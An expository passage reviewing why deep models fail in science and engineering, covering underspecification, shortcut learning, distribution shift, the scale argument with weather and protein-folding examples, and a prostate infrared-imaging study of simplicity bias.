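# Deep models in science and engineering: limits of robustness, interpretability and scalability

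## What changes when a deep model moves into science or engineering

Deep learning builds computer programs from examples. The program is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the examples. The fixed plan of the steps is called the architecture. Researchers developed most of today's common architectures on everyday photographs and text, and ranked them on standard public test sets, or benchmarks, such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Scientists and engineers then trained the same architectures on spectra, tissue scans, molecules, weather fields and readings from machines.

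Deep models often work very well in science and engineering, but sometimes they fail soon after a success. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, describes a drone controlled by a trained network that beat the Swiss racing champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions beat it easily. Other models are robust but so opaque that nobody can find out why they gave an answer, or they cost too much to run on problems of realistic size.

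### Training fixes an average

Take a model f that turns an input x (a scan, say) into a prediction f(x), and a loss ℓ that measures how far the prediction lies from the correct answer y. Given n examples, training looks for an f that makes the average loss small:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This is empirical risk minimisation. "Risk" means expected loss, and "empirical" means computed from the examples at hand. The developer, though, cares about the loss on future cases. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, describe the standard way to estimate it. The developer splits the data at random into three parts, trains candidate models on the first, uses the second to choose among them, and measures the chosen model's error on the third. That error is a fair estimate of the loss on future cases if they are drawn independently from the same distribution as the old ones. This assumption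 is called "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed).

The whole procedure therefore supports only a claim about average performance, and only if the conditions of use match those of training. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) notes that empirical risk minimisation offers no protection when they differ.

### Many models, one score

Suppose an engineer wants to predict bearing wear in a pump from two readings, the vibration v and the motor's temperature rise t. The true wear is 2v, and on the test rig t always equals 10v. Model A computes 2v and Model B computes 0.2t, so both have zero error on every rig measurement, including the held-out ones. The pump is then installed in a factory with a good cooling fan, where it vibrates at 4 but warms up by only 10 degrees. Model A correctly predicts a wear of 8. Model B predicts 2, so the worn bearing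 is not replaced. More measurements from the same rig would not have helped, because they would all have satisfied t = 10v.

Many different models can fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this situation "underspecification" in machine learning, in their paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Deep networks are especially prone to it because they often have more weights than training examples, like a system of equations with more unknowns than equations.

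Even when a scientist has the right equations, fits that match the same data equally well can make very different predictions. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with a textbook model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection D. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the data determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 days gives 0.3, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10 days. They showed two such fits that matched the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The result depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start.

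They tested this directly on deep networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's score on clean images did not usefully predict its score on pixelated ones. Copies of a much larger network averaged 55.5 per cent on the pixelated images, but their standard deviation was still about eight times as large as on clean images.

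They repeated the exercise with ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, this time testing them on a type of camera absent from the training data. Again, the copies diverged more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Some extra spread was likely because there were only 287 images from the new camera, against 3,712 in the standard set. In a statistical test, the probability of a gap that large was under one per cent, although ten copies is a small sample.

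*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that, in 86 per cent of medical-imaging classification papers, the model claimed to be better had a more than 5 per cent chance of not being better. That estimate left out differences between random seeds. Including them means that a claim that one model beats another needs even stronger evidence.

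### What breaks the tie

The model that training returns depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

In the pump example, something as arbitrary as the choice of units can decide which model training produces. Suppose the engineer fits a·v + b·t by gradient descent, the usual training method, which changes the weights step by step in the direction that lowers the loss. Every pair with a + 10b = 2 fits the rig perfectly. Starting from a = b = 0, gradient descent stops at the pair closest to zero, roughly a = 0.02 and b = 0.2. This is almost exactly Model B, and it predicts a wear of about 2.06 in the factory. Gradient descent reaches this pair only because the temperature readings are larger numbers than the vibration readings. If the engineer records temperature in tens of degrees, the same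 procedure still fits the rig with zero error, but it weights the two readings equally and predicts 5.

Every learner needs such preferences. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) credits the computer scientist Tom Mitchell with proving in 1980 that a learner without them can do no better than memorise. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trace a deep network's preferences to its architecture, training data, loss and optimisation method. A convolutional network, for instance, slides the same small filter over the whole image, which makes it hard to base a decision on an object's position. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains the success of very large networks by "soft" biases, meaning that the network could represent almost anything but favours simpler solutions among those that fit the data.

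Neural networks tend to learn easy patterns first and neglect harder ones. This simplicity bias can be a drawback, and *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested where it helps. The paper used a program to search for better activation functions, the nonlinear steps inside a network that do much to produce the bias. For sorting images of handwritten digits into ten classes, the search brought almost no improvement, and one version of it arrived at a function already in wide use. When the networks instead had to predict the digit's value as a number from the same images, the new activation functions did clearly better, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions. This result is relevant to science because much of it involves predicting numbers, but the networks compared had only three layers, so it is only a hint about large models.

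### Shortcuts and distribution shift

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a cause or reliable sign of it elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example in which the training images always showed stars at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network easily classified new images with the same layout, but did no better than chance once the shapes moved, because it had used position and ignored shape. Real cases are similar. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that picked up on a metal token one hospital placed on its X-rays. By identifying the hospital and using its pneumonia rate, the detector scored reasonably well while learning little about pneumonia.

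Shortcuts and underspecification overlap, but they can require different fixes. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious moles. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so any model with the best possible score on such data must use it. Retraining will not remove this shortcut, so the data must be changed. In the retina experiment, some copies performed better than others with the new camera, despite equal scores on the standard test. Fixing that problem requires a further test or constraint that picks the right copy.

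Both problems can stay hidden until the data change. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and Freiesleben and Grote sort it by cause. The cause may be a clinic's new X-ray machine, a virus whose typical symptoms change as it mutates, or an attacker who alters inputs on purpose. Using the model can also cause a shift, as when patients who distrust algorithms avoid a hospital that uses one for triage. Extrapolation, meaning prediction for inputs or outcomes beyond the range of the training data, is an especially difficult case of distribution shift.

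Physicists often train models on simulations and then apply them to real measurements, so any flaw in the simulator carries over unnoticed into the results. Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026) note in *Unknown Unknowns* that what physicists call "systematics", statisticians call "model misspecification" and machine-learning researchers call "distribution shift" are much the same problem.

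### What moves, and what it meets

*Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) orders the kinds of generalisation by how much of a trained model can be kept when it is applied to new data. A network trained on one hospital's scans can be used unchanged on another's. A network trained on photographs needs at least partial retraining for a new kind of data, which raises the question of what exactly the scientist is reusing from the original model.

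Scientists who borrow a deep model may take only its architecture, with its assumptions about which parts of an input belong together. They may also take pretrained weights, so that the network learns from photographs first and then continues training on the few scientific images available. The retina network started from ImageNet weights. Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, warn that such weights suit the statistics of photographs, and cite systems with both colour and thermal cameras that systematically favour the colour channels. Scientists also borrow training recipes, and a common one adds copies of each photograph with randomly altered colours so that the network still recognises a cat in evening light. In an infrared image, the "colour" is the measurement, so altering it changes the chemical information in the image.

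The last thing borrowed is a way of evaluating models, using a random split and a single average score. It is easy to overlook because it involves no code. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues suggest splitting the data along physical lines instead, training on one energy range or experiment and testing on another. Each of the four things can be borrowed without the others, so if a network with ImageNet weights fails on spectra, that is weak evidence against the same architecture trained from scratch.

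The new field differs from the world of photographs in several ways at once:

- Channels carry physical units. A photograph has three, matched to human colour vision, while a scientific image can have thousands, and in the infrared pathology study by Oh and colleagues each one records how strongly tissue absorbs a particular band of light.
- Labels are scarce, since each may need a pathologist, a laboratory test or a week of simulation. Fewer examples leave more models tied.
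- Some totals cannot change. In the epidemic model, the susceptible, infected and recovered always add up to the whole population. A network fitted to the three curves by squared error is free to invent people or lose them.
- Rare events may matter most. If a turbine fails on one day in a thousand, a model that never predicts failure is right 99.9 per cent of the time.
- Errors feed into decisions. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software, the National Academies report recounts, kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", which delayed the braking. On a benchmark, a few mislabelled frames would hardly move the score.

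### Four properties and how to test them

A claim that a model is robust means little unless it specifies what should stay stable and under which changes. Freiesleben and Grote ask for four specifications: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain of changes to consider, and a tolerance. The target is robust if no change in the domain moves it by more than the tolerance. For the retina network, one requirement that a clinic can check is that accuracy (target) falls by at most two points (tolerance) when the camera (modifier) is any of the five types in the clinics (domain). *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) reserves "generalisability" for stable performance on the same distribution, which is the part of robustness that a random test split measures.

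Comparing two models is harder, because the one that loses more accuracy under a shift can still be the more accurate of the two. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) gives the example of one model that drops from 80 to 75 per cent and another that drops from 90 to 76. It proposes measuring "effective robustness", which is a model's accuracy under shift beyond the level expected from its standard accuracy. That expected level is estimated from many ordinary models.

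Making an analysis more robust can also hide a discovery. In 1998 two teams set out to measure how fast the expansion of the universe was slowing and found that it was speeding up. An analysis designed to absorb that discrepancy would have hidden the acceleration. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues therefore want an analysis to absorb only mismatches of no scientific interest.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) distinguishes two things that the word "interpretability" covers in everyday use. Interpretability in the strict sense is the ability to understand or approximate how a model gets from input to output. Explainability is the further step of connecting that understanding to knowledge of the field. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with the wrong value for the gravitational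 constant, because its form would be just as plain. Either property can come from the model's design or from a post-hoc explanation, an account that a separate method produces after training, such as a map of influential pixels.

Scientists can test an explanation of a network by checking whether it predicts the network's behavior. If a chemist concludes that a network relies on one spectral band, removing that band should change the output much more than removing others. How much explanation a scientist needs depends on what the model is for. For a surrogate model, a trained model that replaces a computationally intensive simulation, Gambhir and colleagues accept a black box, provided its users know in physical terms where it stops being valid.

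Scalability is how computation and error change as the problem grows, whether in grid points, atoms, channels or forecast length. Testing it requires measuring both at several problem sizes and counting the resources used to produce the training data. Doubling the resolution of a three-dimensional grid in every direction gives eight times as many cells. A method whose computation grows in proportion to the number of cells then needs eight times as much, while full attention, the step in transformer networks that compares every element with every other, needs 64 times as much. Success with a larger network does not show that a method will work on a larger problem, or the reverse.

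Domain alignment is how well a model's assumptions, inputs and objective fit the signals, laws and decisions of the field that uses it. If people call a model aligned because it worked, the reasoning is circular and alignment explains nothing. They have to name the property beforehand, such as keeping the total mass constant or penalising a missed failure more than a false alarm. Then they have to check that the model has the property and compare it with an otherwise similar model that lacks it, using the same data and computing budget.

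There are three competing explanations for why high-scoring models disappoint in science and engineering. The first is that general architectures are sound and only need to be scaled up with more data, more computing power and larger networks. The second is that the assumptions built into those architectures do not fit scientific signals. The third is that poor evaluation hides what the models can and cannot do.

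## The case for general architectures and scale

The best-known statement of the scale argument is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton saw the same pattern throughout 70 years of research on artificial intelligence. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which improves it for a while. Then progress levels off, and a simpler method that can use far more computing power overtakes the program.

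Sutton's reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it do better over any period slightly longer than a research project. Within one project, the available computing power hardly changes, and expert knowledge looks like the only way to improve results. In 1997 a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that used search and learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries and build only general methods that can find such structure.

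On this view, a model that fails at a new hospital was trained on data from too few hospitals. In the pump example, more readings from the rig did not help, but a single reading from a pump with a better fan would have ruled out Model B. The argument therefore depends on collecting more varied data, not just more of it.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts Sutton's lesson and applies it to biology, arguing that as computing power grows, people will need to know less about proteins to build a system that folds them. It still recommends building a system that works only on proteins. A model can be specialised in its task without containing much expert knowledge.

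Sutton's evidence is historical, as *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) points out, and the history may not carry over. Chess and Go have exact rules, so a program can generate as many practice games as its computers allow, but pathologists' labels can't be generated that way. General architectures also contain assumptions. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) argues that they succeed across fields because their implicit assumptions happen to match the structure of the problems people care about. Sutton's own example from computer vision keeps convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". The defensible version of his argument is that a few broad assumptions and a lot of data work better than many narrow assumptions.

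### Weather forecasts learned from past weather

Weather is probably the best scientific case for scale, because the archive is enormous and new data arrive every hour. A conventional forecast solves the physical equations of the atmosphere on a grid. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading model of this kind, the IFS, and since February 2025 it has also run a data-driven one, the AIFS. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, describe how they built it:

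1. They start with ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather, and use the years 1979 to 2022. ECMWF produces ERA5 by combining old observations with a physics-based model, which fills the gaps between them.
2. They give the network f the state of the atmosphere now, x(0), and six hours ago, x(−6), and train it to predict the state six hours ahead. The loss is the squared error, weighted so that most variables count about equally.
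3. They then make the network continue from its own output. It computes x̂(6) = f(x(0), x(−6)), then x̂(12) = f(x̂(6), x(0)), and so on, in training runs that gradually lengthen to 72 hours. This step teaches the network to cope with its own small errors, which would otherwise build up.
4. To make a real forecast, they feed in ECMWF's latest estimates of the atmosphere and apply f 40 times, which gives ten days. This takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

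The network is a fairly standard transformer between two graph networks, which convert the data to a coarser grid and back. It contains no equations of motion.

In tests on the year 2023, the AIFS's medium-range forecasts stayed as accurate as the IFS's for 12 to 24 hours longer, so its six-day forecast was about as good as the IFS's forecast for five to five and a half days. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AIFS's errors are 5 to 15 per cent lower for most variables. ECMWF also reports errors about 10 per cent lower for wave heights, which a 2026 version added. Other groups find similar margins. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) compares another data-driven model with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast on 69 variables at 40 lead times, and the data-driven model has the lower error in 91 per cent of the combinations.

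The newest of these systems also supports the claim that failures come from a shortage of data. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) trained a larger network than its predecessor and added satellite images and weather-station readings. At first, its temperature predictions were strongly biased in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. The biases shrank greatly when they added 2,000 artificial stations per hour at random locations, with values taken from the gridded archives. At real stations whose data the network had never received, its short-range temperature error was up to 40 per cent lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. High in the atmosphere, its forecasts stayed accurate about six hours further ahead than those of a predecessor published little more than a year earlier, whereas weather forecasting has traditionally gained about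 a day per decade. The network's size, the resolution and the data all changed together, so nobody can credit the gain to size alone.

The AIFS update offers a cleaner comparison between data and built-in knowledge. Moldovan and colleagues attribute most of the improvements outside rainfall to a larger and more recent training dataset. For rainfall, they added a final step that sets negative amounts to zero. When they retrained the model without that step, its rain forecasts were only about as good as the previous version's, so the step improved rainfall forecasts more than the extra data did.

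All of the weather results above are averages over large areas and many forecasts. The squared-error loss is also an average, and training to minimise it can blur forecasts. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances. Forecasting 10 mm for both gives a total squared error of 200 wherever the rain falls. Forecasting 20 mm for one town and none for the other gives 0 or 800, which averages 400. Training therefore favours the blurred forecast, although it is certain to be wrong. The AIFS forecasts falls of more than 10 mm too rarely, partly for this reason and partly because its grid is coarser than that of the IFS, which scores better on such falls.

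WeatherNext 3 reduces the blurring by producing 64 different forecasts and training them on another score, the continuous ranked probability score. For forecasts xᵢ and an outcome y, its simplest form is

mean |xᵢ − y| − ½ mean |xᵢ − xⱼ|

where the second mean runs over all pairs of forecasts. If every forecast gives a town 10 mm, the score is 10. If half give it 20 mm and half give it nothing, the score is 10 − 5 = 5, and lower is better. The network no longer gains by blurring, but the evaluation is still an average, and Rasp and colleagues stop their rainfall test at 4 mm in six hours because heavier falls are too rare to score reliably.

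Whether data-driven weather models outperform physics-based ones can depend on how the forecasts are scored. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, finds that data-driven models consistently predict the tracks of tropical cyclones well. For the conditions that produce thunderstorms, two of them matched or beat ECMWF's model on average error but did not consistently beat it on a score that rewards placing the event in roughly the right area. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), several AI models that were more accurate over all days combined were less accurate on record-breaking ones. The weather evidence strongly supports scale when forecasts are judged on typical days.

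### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the chain. Its designers at Google DeepMind built much knowledge of biology and geometry into the model. It compares the protein with its relatives in other species, because positions that mutate together often touch in the folded shape. It also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and "triangle updates" help keep the entries for any three of them consistent.

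Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced much of AlphaFold 2's geometric machinery with diffusion, a method also used in image generators. They wanted one model for proteins, DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules, and a representation made for amino acids does not suit a drug. They had also noticed that AlphaFold 2 lost only a little accuracy without most of this machinery. They trained the new network to remove random noise added to the true positions of the atoms. To predict a structure, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

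At Apple, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, went further and used only standard transformer blocks, with a closely related training method.

| Built-in part | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 | SimpleFold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with related proteins | Central | Four small blocks | None, but takes input from a pretrained protein language model |
| Pair table with triangle updates | Yes | Yes, largely unchanged | No |
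| What the model positions | A rigid frame per amino acid, plus side-chain angles | Individual atoms | Individual atoms |
| Effect of rotating the molecule | Built in | Learned from rotated examples | Learned from rotated examples |
| Training penalties for impossible chemistry | Yes | No | No |

AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than the previous version on single proteins, pairs of proteins and especially antibodies. On a benchmark of 428 proteins with bound small molecules, it beat traditional docking programs, even though only those programs were given the solved protein structure. SimpleFold, with three billion weights, is competitive with specialised models on standard tests. For AlphaFold 3, Abramson and colleagues changed the training procedure and the range of molecules as well as the architecture, so their result shows that a model can do without the discarded parts, but not that discarding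 them caused the improvement.

The simpler design also introduced new kinds of error. Some molecules come in left- and right-handed forms that are mirror images, and AlphaFold 3 got the handedness wrong in 4.4 per cent of cases on the same benchmark, even though its input included the correct form. The diffusion method also produced spurious ordered structure in parts of proteins that have no fixed shape.

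Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced the invented structure by adding training examples predicted by an earlier AlphaFold, which draws unstructured regions as loose loops. SimpleFold relies much more on predicted structures. Its largest version was trained on about nine million structures, all but roughly 160,000 of them predicted by earlier models. Some of the expert knowledge that Wang and colleagues removed from the architecture was therefore still present in the training data. SimpleFold is still a success for general architectures, but it depended on specialised models that had been built first.

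### General-purpose models and scientific images

The newest form of the argument is that a large general-purpose model, trained on all kinds of text and images, can analyze scientific data directly, without a specialized scientific model. Two benchmarks from 2026 test this claim on images from real laboratory work.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (SEE; Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions from chemistry, biology and materials science. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9 per cent. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3 per cent and the four science-specialised ones 25.0 per cent. Sutton would have predicted that the general-purpose models would do better, but four models is a small sample, and they also differ from the others in size and training.

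*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) contains 161 tasks based on the unpolished images that biotech staff handle at work, such as gels, cell counts and maps of plasmids (rings of DNA). Scientists in the relevant field find the tasks straightforward, but the two best models answered only 26.5 per cent correctly on average. Even that average overstates how dependable the models are, because every model got fewer than 17 per cent of the tasks right in all three attempts.

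Lau and colleagues attribute 83 to 93 per cent of each model's failures to misreading the image, which includes miscounting, picking the wrong value and overlooking a feature. Misapplied scientific principles account for at most 6.4 per cent. When asked which parts of a plasmid map were at least 600 units long, one model relied on the typical length of such parts instead of measuring those on the map. Han and colleagues find the same pattern in SEE, where imprecise reading was the most common cause of error and prior knowledge overriding the image came second. When they removed the images, accuracy fell by 14.5 points on average, but only 9.2 per cent of the models' answers mentioned that the evidence was missing.

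Defenders of scale can reasonably reply that more computation can draw out knowledge a model already has. When Lau and colleagues let the same models write code to crop, enlarge and measure the images, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 24.4 to 65.8 per cent. Its weights had not changed, so it must already have had much of the necessary knowledge. This approach used 10 to 432 times as many tokens (the units of text in which developers measure a model's work), depending on the model and the software around it, and one weaker model got worse.

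In SEE, tools raised the best score, Gemini 4 Argon's, only from 54.9 to 56.1 per cent. This understates the benefit of tools, because that model could search the web but could not run code on the images. Even among the ten models that could do both, however, the largest gain was about nine points. Han and colleagues found that tool use corrected 708 wrong answers but made 250 right answers wrong. They conclude that more data or larger models alone are unlikely to close the gap, but they did not test this by varying either.

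### Agents that call a solver

A general language model can also use existing physics software. It acts as an agent that writes the program, runs the solver and checks the output. The solver solves the equations, so the model does not have to learn them from examples.

*LQCDMASTER* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent for lattice quantum chromodynamics, which computes the properties of particles like the proton from the theory of the strong nuclear force. A physicist describes the quantity to compute in ordinary language. The agent then plans the calculation, writes a script for an existing software library, criticises and rewrites it, and runs a test. On 70 research tasks, 63 of its programs reproduced the results of expert-written code to within about one part in a trillion, and three more differed only by an overall sign. The agent needed 4 to 11 minutes where experts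 needed one to eight hours per type of task, but the main computation that follows takes just as long.

Gao and colleagues compared every program with a reference and required near-exact agreement, so this evidence, unlike the weather evidence, does not rest on an average error. It is weaker support for Sutton's advice, though, because expert knowledge has moved from the network into the tools around it. The underlying model, GPT-5.4, is general, but experts wrote the instructions that guide it, and a separate conventional program handles the most error-prone algebra, which lists every way of pairing up the quarks. For the triton, a nucleus of three particles, there are 2,880 terms.

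The remaining four programs, all from the hardest group of 15 tasks, ran without error messages but gave wrong numbers. Only comparison with expert code revealed the mistakes. No such code exists for a quantity that nobody has computed before, so when Gao and colleagues used the agent to calculate one, they had to write a second program independently to check the result.

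## The case that standard models do not fit scientific signals

Oh and colleagues think general architectures carry narrower assumptions than the scale argument implies. In that argument, the assumptions are few and broad, and suit spectra as well as photographs. Researchers rank new methods on photographs, keep the ones that do well and build the next ones on them, so the surviving methods may have become suited to what people can see. Oh and colleagues call this a form of survival bias, and add that convolution and attention were both partly inspired by human vision.

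Many people who work with scientific images would agree that a standard network is a reasonable starting point and that knowledge of the field adds a few points to its score. Oh and colleagues go further, arguing that a standard network can fail outright on scientific images while still scoring well enough that nobody notices. To test this, they needed scientific and ordinary images of the same object, which cancer pathology provides.

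### One piece of tissue, two images

To look for cancer, pathologists stain thin slices of tissue with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, which turn cell nuclei blue or purple and most of the rest pink. They then judge the shapes and arrangement of the cells. Infrared imaging needs no dye. It records how the molecules at each spot vibrate, which shows the chemical makeup of the tissue (Bhargava, 2023, *Digital Histopathology by Infrared Spectroscopic Imaging*). *Mid-infrared microscopy for label-free digital staining*, for example, links absorption near 1,241 cm⁻¹ (waves per centimetre) to phosphate in nucleic acids, and absorption near 1,556 and 1,641 cm⁻¹ to proteins.

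Infrared light leaves the tissue intact, so Oh and colleagues could image each section first and stain it afterwards:

1. They took 51 frozen sections of prostate tissue from 14 patients at the Mayo Clinic and recorded each one in ten infrared bands.
2. They stained the same sections, photographed them in ordinary colour and aligned the two images.
3. They cut the images into 9,639 square tiles, each about a millimetre across, and labelled every tile as tumorous or not under expert guidance. About 31 per cent were tumorous.
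4. They trained one ResNet-50 on the infrared tiles and another on the stained ones, both from random starting weights. Weights pretrained on photographs therefore cannot explain the result.
5. They repeated this on 15 random splits of the patients, with about 70 per cent for training and the rest for testing. No patient was on both sides of a split.

| Input | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test AUROC |
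|---|---|---|---|
| Stained slides | 90.1% | 83.9% | 90.8% |
| Infrared, ten bands | 87.6% | 76.4% | 83.0% |
| Stained images generated from infrared | 89.5% | 83.2% | 89.4% |

AUROC is the probability that the network gives a random tumour tile a higher score than a random healthy one.

The infrared network was 7.5 points less accurate than the stained-slide network. Always answering "no tumour" would be right about 69 per cent of the time, and the infrared network improved on that by only about seven points, compared with about 15 for the stained-slide network. Without the stained slides for comparison, the infrared network's 76.4 per cent might have seemed a decent result on a difficult task.

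Oh and colleagues tested whether the infrared images lack the necessary information. They trained one network to turn an infrared image into a picture of the stained slide, then trained a ResNet-50 on these generated pictures. A generated picture cannot contain more information about the correct label than the infrared image it was made from. Joined end to end, the converter and the classifier are also a single neural network that takes infrared images and scores 83.2 per cent. A good network for the infrared data therefore exists, but ordinary training did not produce it.

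However, that combined network was trained for longer and on more detailed targets. The converter trained for 15,000 steps, with the colour of every pixel in the stained slide as its target. The infrared classifier trained for 1,000 steps, with one yes-or-no label for each tile of about 65,000 pixels. The check shows that the infrared data contained the information, but not whether the architecture or the sparse labels kept the infrared classifier from using it.

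### How a good signal can stop the learning

Oh and colleagues blame simplicity bias, the preference of networks for easy patterns. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) shows how extreme this bias can be. The experiments used data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly, including images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. When the researchers scrambled the simple feature in the test data, the AUROC fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. When they scrambled all the complex features instead, it stayed at 100 per cent. The networks had learned nothing useful from the complex features, whatever the architecture. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later defined the bias rigorously and showed that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer.

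In the prostate data the simple feature is the spectrum, and it is good but not perfect. Oh and colleagues point to three of its properties:

- It is easy to learn, because the values are already in the pixels and the network does not have to combine neighbouring pixels to get them.
- It is nearly sufficient. A network that received only the average spectrum of each tile classified 82.6 per cent of the training tiles correctly.
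- It is partly causal. Tumours really do differ in their chemistry, and the same network was right on 76.0 per cent of the tiles from new patients.

Near-sufficiency matters because tiles that the network already classifies correctly and confidently contribute little to further training. The usual classification loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The gradient of this loss with respect to the network's final score has magnitude 1 − p, which is 0.5 for a tile at p = 0.5 but only 0.05 for a tile at p = 0.95. Once the network can classify most tiles from the spectrum, few tiles still produce a large gradient. Learning to recognise the shape of a gland would take many coordinated changes in the weights and would help only with those few.

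Oh and colleagues propose that the network then adapts its spectral features to fit the tiles it still gets wrong, for instance by using a slight gradient across the tile. Such features fit the training patients but often fail on others. With stained slides, colour alone does badly, so errors on most tiles keep changing the network during training until it learns shapes and textures.

When Oh and colleagues removed the hardest five per cent of the training tiles, the infrared network's test accuracy rose by 2.4 points. This result fits this account particularly well, because removing the tiles should have lowered accuracy if they had taught the network something general about tumours.

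The easy feature in the prostate data is medically sound, so this failure differs from the usual shortcut, in which a network picks up on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's metal token. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) had already found that simplicity bias can do harm in balanced data without an obvious shortcut, because some groups are harder for the network than others.

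### Removing the picture

If the infrared network uses only spectra, its accuracy should not depend on spatial detail. Oh and colleagues tested this by replacing each tile with its average spectrum, so that every pixel held the same ten numbers, and retraining the network. Test accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The same treatment of the stained slides lowered accuracy by more than 20 per cent, which left that network no better than always answering "no tumour".

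The full and averaged infrared networks also tended to fail on the same tiles. Their answers agreed 84 per cent of the time, whereas two networks of that accuracy with unrelated errors would agree about 64 per cent of the time. On the training tiles, however, the full-image network scored about five points higher than the averaged one, so it had learned something from the layout of the tissue that did not help with new patients.

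Oh and colleagues also altered one aspect of the test images at a time and measured how much the network's output changed. Band values accounted for 79 per cent of the infrared network's total response, shape for 20 per cent and texture for one per cent. In the stained-slide network, each of the three accounted for more than 20 per cent. This comparison slightly favours their conclusion, since disturbing ten channels changes an image more than disturbing three. But filtering the images by the size of their patterns gave a similar result. More than 70 per cent of the infrared network's response came from very broad patterns, with fewer than four cycles across a tile, while the stained-slide network responded most to the finest detail.

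The best evidence for the mechanism comes from networks trained on a single band each. The more useful a band's values were for spotting tumours, the less the network trained on it responded to fine detail. Its accuracy did not depend noticeably on the band's usefulness. The patients, labels, architecture and number of channels were the same for every network, so none of them can explain the difference in response to fine detail.

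### Too many channels, or too few dimensions

The ten channels themselves might be the problem, since more channels give a network more chances to fit noise, and the stained slides have only three. Oh and colleagues tested this by compressing the ten bands to three in three ways. Principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of bands that vary most, gave 69.6 per cent. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and restore its input, gave 68.5 per cent, and a small network trained on the tumour labels gave 74.3 per cent. All three were worse than the 76.4 per cent from the original ten bands. On its own, this is a weak test, because compression can discard useful information and so mask any benefit from having fewer channels.

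A better test is the effective dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the network's internal description of a tile can vary. The last layer of ResNet-50 describes each tile with 2,048 numbers. If they all rose and fell together, the tiles would lie along a line in this 2,048-dimensional space, and the effective dimension would be one.

One way to estimate the dimension is to compare each tile's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in that space. If the points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the ratio of the second distance to the first exceeds x with probability x⁻ᵈ. On a line, the second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the first for half of the points. In 44 dimensions, the second neighbour is less than 1.6 per cent further away than the first for half of the points.

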